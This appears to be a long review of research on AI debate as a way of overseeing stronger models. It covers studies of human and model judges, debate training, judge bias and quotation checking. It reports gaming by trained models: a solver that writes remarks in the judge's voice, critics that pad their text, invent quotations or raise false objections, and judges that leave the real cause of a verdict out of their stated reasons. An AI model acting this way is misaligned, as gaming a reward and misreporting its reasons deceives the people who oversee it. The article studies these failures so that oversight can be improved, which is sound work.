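
The researchers collected 507 judgments from people across five experiments. Their main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate alone. Before reading, 41.3% of them were right, and afterwards 57.6% were. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In consultancy, where 80 people questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

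Debate clearly improved people's accuracy, but it didn't make them reliable. Afterward, 57.6% of the 92 people chose the correct statement, which is close enough to the 50% expected from guessing that luck could explain the difference. Part of the improvement was recovery from a low starting point, because the researchers had written the false statements to sound plausible and had recruited about as many people with mistaken beliefs about the wider topic as with correct ones. Among the 45 with mistaken beliefs, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong statement.

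The models started much higher. The table shows the percentage of right answers when the researchers planted no belief in the judge.

| Judge | Before the debate | After | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | yes |

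Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by more than six points, which could still be chance (p = 0.068), and it did no better with a consultant. Gemma, a small open model, lost a third of its accuracy and ended up worse than random guessing. Carro and colleagues conclude that people correct themselves through debate and weaker models mostly don't. That is true of how accuracy changed, but all five of the large commercial models were still right far more often after a debate than the people were. These models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate, and it could confuse them.

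To give the models something to unlearn, the researchers also instructed half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic and the other half to hold a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.25% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.79% to 60.86%, while that of the other three commercial models hardly changed. The researchers had told the judges to keep their assigned perspective but revise it for good reasons, so a judge that kept its belief may have been following instructions.

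Adding judges improved accuracy more when the judges were people than when they were models. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. Talking the debate over in a chat room did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

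With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the accuracy of majority voting rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, a difference within chance, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Figures near 50% are unsurprising because half of the panels had a majority of judges with a planted false belief. When the copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. When no consensus was required, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it in only 17.7%.

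Panels of different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. But the judges on these panels also had invented personal backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variety of models or the variety of backgrounds made the difference.

### Letting the two sides agree

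A debater with a fixed position can't concede, so the judge always has to settle a dispute between two models that know more than it does. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a procedure that lets the models concede. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models gave different answers, one of them correct. In the debate condition, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, each model looked for the crux, the premise or step on which the two answers differ. It then weighed the other side's evidence and either kept its answer or adopted the other one. The exchange ended when the models agreed, or after five turns, and a weak judge read the transcript and answered the question.

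The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were right 19.6% of the time without help, 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. Disagreement resolution, the cooperative method, won in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, models and question set. Judges also did better than with debate when they saw two arguments from models that never read each other's; they were then right 57.0% of the time. The clash between the debaters seems to have confused these very weak judges.

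The judge doesn't deserve credit for the improvement. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. According to Jiang and colleagues' own analysis, when the models nearly always agree, the accuracy of the verdict is roughly the probability that they agree on the truth. The judge's ability then hardly matters, and the two models effectively decide the verdict that was supposed to check their work.

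Disagreement resolution reached 62.1% accuracy on these questions, slightly below the 64.6% that the better model of each pair achieved with its initial answers. A supervisor who knew which model was better could have used those answers instead. On one exam-style collection, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often talked each other into a shared wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The judges scored about 38% on that collection after disagreement resolution, compared with 57% when they read two separate arguments.

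Stronger judges did about three points better with debate than with disagreement resolution, presumably because they could make use of the opposing arguments. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models reason honestly, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either method. Their result is good evidence for letting honest models concede when a weak judge needs an answer. Adversarial debate is meant for models that argue to win even when they are wrong, and reinforcement learning can produce such models.

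### Training a solver on the judge's votes

Researchers first tried to train debaters that would help the judge. A 2023 attempt brought no significant improvement. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using questions about stories the judge had not read. Each debater had to argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

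Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked in August 2026 whether training on debate verdicts produces a better solver. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges only whether the final answer is correct. Its eight votes determine how the reward is split, with r going to the solver and 1 − r to the critic. Training updates the shared model in both roles but leaves the judge frozen, so it can't correct the judge's tendency to be misled.

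The team compared this with two other ways of training the same model. In the baseline, the judge reads the solution without a critic, and its votes are the reward. In the other, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Because this last method uses an answer key, its result is roughly the best that the judge-based methods could be expected to reach. For those methods, the team used the key only to measure what happened during training, not to set the reward.

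On problems held back from training, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, which trained on the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The two-point gain is modest, and the results come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the key. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but concedes that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

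After the peak, accuracy fell in the baseline even as the reward kept rising, while accuracy with debate levelled off and stayed near its best. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train past that point, so the practical difference between the methods is larger than two points.

The team also followed the judge's own reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

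MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of right solutions it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are right.

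Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solver gets 75 of 100 problems right. At first the judge accepts 70 of the 75 right solutions and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.80 and the coefficient is 0.58. Later the solver has become more persuasive but no better at mathematics, and the judge accepts all 75 right solutions and 23 of the wrong ones. The reward has risen to 0.98, but the coefficient has dropped to 0.25. The baseline runs followed this pattern, and the coefficient fell steadily during training. With debate, it stayed high for much longer.

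The baseline solver learned tricks that had little to do with mathematics. It inserted remarks in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic, as if someone had already checked the solution. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic took part, the solver still took shortcuts but didn't develop the impersonations.

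A further experiment may explain why such tricks spread so easily. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained with the answer key did clearly worse on new problems, while the model trained on the judge's votes still earned rewards on them fairly well. Kenton and colleagues suggest that learning to persuade the judge carried over better than learning mathematics because a judge's weaknesses are much the same whatever the question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

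### The critic hacks the judge too

Debate protects the judge from the solver by adding a critic, but the critic also gains from the judge's mistakes. In early runs without a length limit, the critic's texts grew longer and longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favored long text. Kenton and colleagues report in a companion article that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. To get their results, they had to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deduct reward for exceeding the limit. They now consider judge hacking the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players.

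A critic limited to 100 words may not have room to explain a subtle error, and the limit doesn't prevent other tricks. Late in training, the critic sometimes pointed to steps that the solver had really skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals to insist that a flaw was catastrophic. One version of the critic was told to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another was told to find the strongest evidence against them, but both ended up behaving the same way because they got more reward for winning.

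The DeepMind team is fairly unconcerned about a dishonest critic as long as the solver gets better, because after training they discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. Their argument works if false critiques reduce the reward for right solutions less than true critiques reduce the reward for wrong ones. It fails when critiques sway the judge regardless of the mathematics, as in the runs without a word limit.

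The team then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. The critic responded by making up quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. A program could catch the made-up quotations by searching the solution for them. When the solver was allowed a reply, the judge did better, and the solver was nearly as accurate as under the normal judge with a single critique. Elasky and colleagues found that replies added nothing, but their critics weren't trained to win, and a reply is worth more when the critic may be lying.

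A critic that can tell whether a solution is right may still fail to convince such a judge. In one test, the team trained only the critic, on fixed solutions with known answers. The critic learned well when it was rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or too hard to shift from its initial assessment. Either way, the result resembles the second condition of Elasky and colleagues, that a good critic is useful only if the judge makes proper use of the critic's arguments.

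Wells, Velja and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with less reassuring results, as Kenton and colleagues note. Their solver and critic, both copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, debated solutions to school competition problems before a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections to every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

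The solver improved even though the judge was getting worse. Training on a harsh judge's verdicts can still improve a solver, provided that right solutions lose less often than wrong ones. If a right solution wins two votes out of eight and a wrong one wins none, training still favours the right one. The reward stops being useful once the critic wins as often against right solutions as against wrong ones.

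The DeepMind team attributes some of the difference to the setup. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words) to leave room for improvement. DeepMind used harder problems and stronger models. The two experiments also used different judges and length rules, so comparing them can't isolate what kept the DeepMind judge reliable. The collapse in DeepMind's own unrestricted runs suggests that the word limits were a large part of the reason.

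Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to study the question with fewer resources. The group generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, had a weaker judge score every pair, and favoured the solutions that won most often. This imitates the pressure of training without changing the model. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this on programming and on formal proofs. On the third task, a set of puzzles, the judge's scores were a good enough guide without a critic.

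Selecting the most damaging critiques as well brought no clear further gain, so an ordinary critic with instructions seemed to be enough. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, by contrast, a critic that stayed fixed while the solver trained did no better than the baseline. The results may differ because selection only chooses among things the model already writes, while training can discover new tricks that a fixed critic can't adapt to. The selection experiment was also small. Arcadia Alignment used 28 problems in its main tests, at roughly 500 dollars each for the debaters' text, and says it could have missed a small benefit.

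### Seeing the hacking requires an answer key

In the DeepMind baseline, the reward rose throughout training, as it would have if the solver had been steadily improving at mathematics. The judge's explanations couldn't have revealed the problem, because the judge was in effect persuaded by the wrong answers it voted for. The team could distinguish greater persuasiveness from better mathematics only because it had the correct answer to every problem. It needed those answers to calculate the accuracy curve and the correlation coefficient, and to find that debate helped.

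Developers most want a judge for tasks such as open-ended research, which have no answer key. Nobody could compute the coefficient on these tasks, so a fall in it would go unnoticed. Kenton and colleagues also expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to spot there than in mathematics, so debate's success on competition problems may not carry over.

Even in mathematics, the answer key covers only the final answer, so a solver can get full marks for reaching the right number by faulty reasoning. Grading only the final answer also makes the judge's work harder. If the critic shows that one step is wrong, the final answer may still be right, and the judge has to solve the problem itself to find out. The judge's work would be easier if it could reject a solution for one demonstrated error, but the answer key could then no longer show whether the verdict was right.

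For tasks without an answer key, the DeepMind team suggests training with small models and reserving a stronger model to grade the results. The stronger model would catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge. It would miss any error that both models make, and models from the same developer may well share many errors.

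## Do the judge's stated reasons show what decided the verdict?

Nobody can read a neural judge's calculation, but an experimenter can test its stated reason. The experimenter keeps the arguments fixed, changes something that should make no difference, and checks whether the verdict and the stated reason change.

In the kettle case, the experimenter could run the judge twice on the same four texts, adding a note that Debater A is a lawyer in the first run and the same note about Debater B in the second. If the judge picks A in the first run and B in the second, each time saying the winner had better evidence, the evidence can't explain the change in verdict, because it was the same in both runs. The note made the difference, but the judge didn't mention it in either explanation.

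Such a test can reveal an unfaithful explanation, but a judge can pass it and still misreport what decided its verdict. A judge that ignores the note about lawyers may still favour the longer speech without saying so. It may also reach its verdict from the evidence but cite the wrong part of that evidence.

### Hints that models follow but don't mention

Researchers first ran these tests on models that answer questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer in the prompt could sway a model's answer even when its written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

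*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open models and 498 questions. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a recent DeepSeek model. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

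These models write a long working text before they answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. A neural judge's published reason is part of its answer, so a developer who can read the working text may learn more than a debater or user who sees only the published reason. However, a keyword search can't easily distinguish an admission that the hint changed the answer from a passing mention of the hint, so the 87.5% figure may be too high.

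Another kind of test alters the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. The results varied widely between tasks, so a model may give faithful reasons on one kind of question but not on another.

### Labels that move verdicts without appearing in the reasons

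Judges that compare texts also omit influences on their verdicts from their stated reasons. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reported that labels giving a text's author or date shifted the verdicts of two judges, whose explanations often didn't mention the labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. Each judge picked the better text in a pair and gave a brief reason. The researchers added labels to the prompt, for instance dating the first text to 1950 and the second to 2025, then swapped the labels in a second run. They measured how much the swap changed how often each judge chose the first text, and how often its reasons mentioned the labels.

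The date labels shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual answers by 30 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned them. They shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, and its explanations didn't mention them either. The researchers counted mentions across all explanations, including those for verdicts the label hadn't changed, so even a judge that reported its reasons accurately would mention the labels in well under 100% of them. With a 30-point shift, though, such a judge would have mentioned the dates in a good share of its explanations.

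Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was about 18 points on factual answers and 23 on stories. Explanations mentioned the label 10% of the time for factual answers and 2% for stories. Labels therefore affected verdicts more, and were mentioned less, where quality is a matter of taste. The mention rates make the explanations look slightly less complete than they were, because they include labels for the author's gender, which barely affected the verdicts and so needed no mention.

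An explanation can mention a factor that had almost no effect, as well as omit one that had a large effect. Alibaba's Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, although swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only 3 points.

### Five ways of labelling the same two summaries

A label might change what an explanation praises without appearing in it, and counting mentions of the label would miss this. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried to measure this effect in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, using 1,000 summaries of texts on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. The judge reads a document and two summaries of it, then picks one or calls a tie and explains its decision in two to four sentences.

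In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. One summary was labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program that copies out important sentences.

In the blind condition, the judge sees no labels. In the true condition, it sees the standard labels, and in the flipped condition, it sees them swapped. For two paraphrases by the same model, even the "true" labels are partly fictional. In the placebo condition, each summary carries a badge that looks credible but gives no information about the summary. In the reveal-after condition, the judge decides with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and may revise its verdict.

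Tapwal and colleagues call a judge cue-invariant if it meets two conditions. Let X be the texts, C the labels, r the judge's ranking and e its explanation. The first condition is

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

In words, once the texts are fixed, the labels don't change the probability of any verdict. The second condition is

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Here φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label, and E is the average. The second condition holds when the labels don't change these properties on average. Outcome anchoring means breaking the first condition, and rationale anchoring means breaking the second. A judge that picks the same summary every time can still break the second condition if, for example, it praises the summary's fluency when the label names a language model and its closeness to the source when the label names the older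 program.

Five small open models served as judges. The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1 when it gave its verdict directly in 1,000 comparisons.

| Judge | Blind | True | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

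Without labels, the judges split almost evenly between the two summaries. With the true labels, which credited summary 1 to a language model, three of the five judges chose summary 1 every time. The texts were the same, so this is outcome anchoring on a large scale. Even the placebo badges moved every judge by at least 200 verdicts, four towards summary 1 and the fifth, Qwen, towards summary 2.

When the labels were flipped, all five judges still mostly chose summary 1. If they favoured whichever summary carried the language-model label, they should have switched to summary 2. Tapwal and colleagues describe this result in one place as strong anchoring, but their own measure of anchoring, which counts only movement towards the favoured label, is about zero. The counts show that the labels affected the verdicts, but not that the judges acted on what the labels said.

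In the reveal-after condition, the judges revised 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts. Mistral revised 76% of its verdicts, although it had chosen summary 1 every time under either set of labels and so had no obvious reason to change them. It may have treated the correction itself as evidence that its first verdict was wrong.

The evidence about the explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues measured how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. They turned each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computed the distance (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of two lists (1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions). They reported distances of about 0.75 to 0.81. Taken literally, this means a cosine of −0.5 or lower, which would be surprising for two comments on the same pair of summaries. When the team instead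 padded one summary with redundant text, the distance for direct verdicts was only 0.14 to 0.18.

A second measure scores an explanation 1 if it is closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label. Mistral averaged about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three at most 0.10. An explanation that ignored the labels wouldn't necessarily score zero, and Tapwal and colleagues don't report scores for blind explanations as a baseline. The experiment therefore shows outcome anchoring much more clearly than rationale anchoring.

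When the two summaries were identical except for their labels, the judges called a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases. The labels seem to influence a judge only when the texts differ at least slightly, giving it a difference it can use to justify a choice.

### Locking the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the order in which the judge writes. Before giving a verdict, the judge makes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes or cites the passage behind each note. The notes are then locked so the judge can't edit them. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The total scores determine the verdict, and the judge must refer to the locked evidence in a one-sentence justification.

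In the kettle case, the judge would have to record, before picking a winner, that A quoted a clause on delivery and B quoted none. If it then picked B, its notes would be evidence against the verdict.

The lock made the judges much steadier. With true labels, they called a tie in 825 to 925 of 1,000 cases, almost exactly as often as without labels. They split their other verdicts almost evenly. After a reveal, they revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

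The team also had the judges go through the same four criteria without locking any notes. This helped when there were no labels, since the judges called most pairs ties. With true labels, Mistral still chose summary 1 in 920 cases and summary 2 in 4. When the researchers padded one summary or gave it a more confident tone, judges using the criteria without locked notes moved further towards it (8 to 14 points) than judges giving a direct verdict (4 to 11 points). Locked notes kept the movement to 2 points or less. Asking a judge for more reasoning can therefore make it easier to sway. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges gave an assertive tone extra credit under criteria such as fluency.

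Much of the improvement from locking the evidence consists of ties. A tie is the right answer for two equivalent summaries, but a dispute about whether a kettle came back in time needs a winner. The experiment doesn't show whether the lock helps a judge choose correctly when one side is better. It also covers only summaries and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and its results have no confidence intervals.

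Locked notes can also be unfaithful. Under the printed instructions, the judge can see the labels while it writes the notes, so a label can influence which passages it quotes. An outsider can check the quotations and the arithmetic, but cannot check how the judge got from the notes to the scores, which is true of any score sheet.

### What researchers have tested on debates

No published study appears to have changed something irrelevant in a debate transcript and then checked whether the judge's stated reasons reveal its effect. Some have tested only the verdicts. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge debates between users of debate.org and compared the verdicts with the audience's votes. In a sample balanced for who spoke last and who won, GPT-3.5 picked the supporting side as the winner in 61% of the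 debates where that side spoke last, and in 33% of those where its opponent did. Asking for the loser instead of the winner cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 82% to 38%, but GPT-4's only from 84% to 81%. The researchers told both models to give the result "without any other words", so there were no stated reasons to check.

Debates between models show similar effects. Khan, Hughes and colleagues report in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that judges could favour answer A over answer B even after the arguments swapped places. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) describes a test that swaps the speaking order and the names of the sides in debates about 200 news items, but compares only the judge's scores.

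*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) grouped the explanations that a Llama judge gave for its scores of debate speeches into recurring points of praise and criticism. Speeches from higher-scoring sources received a larger share of praise. So the explanations fit the scores, but a judge that scored speeches on style and then wrote praise to match the scores would produce the same pattern.

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the qualities a judge approves of in a debater's reasoning lead to right answers, using essays, mathematics and factual questions. One debater builds a case and the other looks for flaws. A judge scores each debater from 1 to 3 on following instructions, justifying claims and citing evidence. If it finds a severe failure, such as invented evidence, the debater's total drops to zero.

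The published results don't show whether the judge's stated reasons reflect what decided the verdict. They cover only essay scoring, with GPT-4o-mini as both debaters and GPT-5-mini as the judge. They compare the judge's scores with the debaters' confidence (the probability that the debating model gave to each piece of text as it wrote), not with the correctness of the final answers. The average correlation was 0.335 for the debater building the case and 0.177 for the critic. These figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of measuring confidence and reported the strongest correlation for each criterion.

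### Replacing the judge, or asking another to check it

A verdict can also depend on which model judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and replaced the judge, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases from the company MiniMax. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the smallest Qwen model to 61.7% with the next size up. On PandaLM, a broader set, the largest Qwen model scored 76.9%, slightly below the smallest model's 77.9%. No upgrade from one MiniMax release to the next made a statistically significant difference.

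The order of the answers still affected better judges, but less. Swapping the order changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen model's verdicts on LLMBar and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. The effect of meaningless padding also fell, from 0.547 to about 0.13 on the study's scale. Even a fairly accurate judge may therefore decide about one close case in eight by position, whatever reasons it gives about content.

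Replacing a judge that prefers long answers can also introduce a preference for short ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested how judges respond to filler in an answer. A Llama judge and two others preferred the longer version, by 0.24 to 0.44 on the study's scale. A Claude judge leaned towards the shorter one, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

Running one judge several times gives little protection against its errors. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes by the same Qwen model on LLMBar had error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972, where 1 would mean that the votes were always wrong on the same items. Five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

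The same study shows that a verdict can come from the program running the debate, which the judges' stated reasons couldn't reveal. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. When the smallest Qwen model debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, the final decisions were 31.7 points more accurate than those in the first round. But if the program couldn't read a response, it recorded the verdict as A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. It didn't save the responses or record how often this happened, so an unknown share of the improvement may come from how the program handled unreadable text rather than from the debate.

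A developer might ask a second model whether the first one's reasons are accurate. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this on explanations of denied requests. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for having correct reasons, but their ratings hardly distinguished the explanations that matched the actual decision from those that didn't. The judges' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that matched gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that didn't, was 0.54 to 0.56. Guessing would give 0.5.

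A more specific question worked far better. One judge scored 0.97 when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. The judge's answer is a prediction, which someone can test by changing those facts and resubmitting the request. Explanations of debate verdicts could be tested the same way. If a judge says "A won because of the delivery clause", then A should lose when someone removes the clause.

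### Are human judges any more transparent?

A defender of neural judges could reply that human verdicts are opaque too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested people much as others have tested models, by changing how a debater argues a case. Two language models debated who was guilty in one of four detective stories. One accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and each made three speeches.

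In the manipulated versions, one side tried to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. It relied on information from early in the debate (anchoring), used logical fallacies, used technical jargon, or argued at greater length. This side accused the real culprit in some debates but not in others, which separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

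Across all four manipulations, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the manipulation (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is half the difference between how often people chose a side when it used the manipulation and how often they chose it when its opponent did. The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the rhetoric worked overall, but not which kinds did. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so people who preferred them weren't necessarily responding to length alone.

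The researchers also selected the debates for their effect on models. Six language models judged each debate beforehand. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest. This selection means that the 8.6 points may overstate the effect of ordinary persuasive writing, and that the study can't show whether people are easier or harder to sway than models.

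After giving their verdicts, only 30% of the people who had read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation. The 88 people who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Each side was manipulated equally often, so if the rhetoric had no effect, people would have chosen the manipulated side about 50% of the time. The whole shift toward that side therefore seems to come from people who didn't identify it as manipulated.

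That doesn't prove that spotting the manipulation protected them. The questions about bias came after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more likely to call its arguments manipulative. In that case, the reported awareness would itself be an after-the-fact justification. Those who identified the type of manipulation also chose the manipulated side less often (46% versus 60%), but there were only 33 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

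People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. This gap looks much larger than the effect of the rhetoric, but it may partly reflect which stories were easier, because each story had a fixed speaking order. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two.

The reply is therefore partly right, since irrelevant features influence people too, and most of them don't notice. But people's confidence may be a better guide to whether their verdicts are correct than a model's confidence is. Carro and colleagues found that people's judgments after a debate were more reliable when they were highly confident. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on transcripts where human judges were underconfident, so a confident verdict from a model deserves less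 trust than one from a person.

Neural judges are easier to test than human ones. A person who has read a debate can't judge it afresh with one detail changed. Each of the 369 participants saw only one version, so the result is an average, and nobody knows which of them would have accused someone else without the manipulation. A developer can run a neural judge on both versions, with random variation switched off, and see whether the change alters each verdict.

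## What checks can be added around a neural judge?

Rerunning a judge with one detail changed can show that the detail mattered, but someone has to suspect that detail first. Developers can also use other programs to test parts of a debate or verdict. These programs can look up a debater's quotation, run a piece of code, or try to reproduce the judge's decisions with something simpler. Unlike locking a judge's notes, these checks don't change how the judge works.

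### Checking that a quotation is real

A judge that can't see the source can't tell whether a quoted passage is invented. Khan, Hughes and colleagues dealt with this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where the debaters had read a story and the judge had not. Debaters put special marks around each passage they quote. A program then searches the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labels the quotation verified or unverified. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations.

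The program confirms that the quoted words occur in the source in that order. It doesn't check the surrounding sentences or whether the words support the debater's claim. Suppose the shop's terms in the kettle case read: "For sale items, the 30 days run from the date of order. For all other items, they run from delivery." If Debater B quotes "the 30 days run from the date of order", the program verifies it, even though the kettle wasn't on sale. The program also ignores punctuation. If the shop's help page has the question "The 30 days run from the order?" followed by the answer no, a debater can replace the question mark with a full stop and the program will still verify the quote.

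Selective quotation caused errors in the experiment. Consultants arguing for a wrong answer often quoted genuine passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that would have refuted it. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, but only after finding it. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer quoted poorly. In 26% of them, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

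Quotations still helped judges when Khan and colleagues compared debates that contained only arguments, only quotations, or both. GPT-4-Turbo judges did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone, because free-form arguments gave the side with the wrong answer more room to persuade. The comparison removed the quotations along with their labels, so it doesn't show how much the "verified" and "unverified" labels contributed. Judges sometimes believed unverified quotations against their instructions. A developer could prevent this by deleting those quotations before the judge reads the debate.

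Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, used the same check in debates where the judge could also see the source. Two models looked for errors in 420 GPT-4 responses, such as a mathematics problem that broke one of the requirements for writing it, and debated only if their initial answers differed. In this method, called ColMAD, each debater defends its answer but is also told to supply missing evidence, accept the other side's valid points and name a possible flaw in its own argument. The debaters also quote the requirements, and a program verifies the quotations.

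The team scored each method by F2, a version of F1 that penalizes missed errors more than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B debated, and GPT-4o-mini also judged. Over ten runs, ColMAD averaged 83.5 out of 100. Debaters who sought a consensus scored 82.1, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0, and competitive debate scored 62.1.

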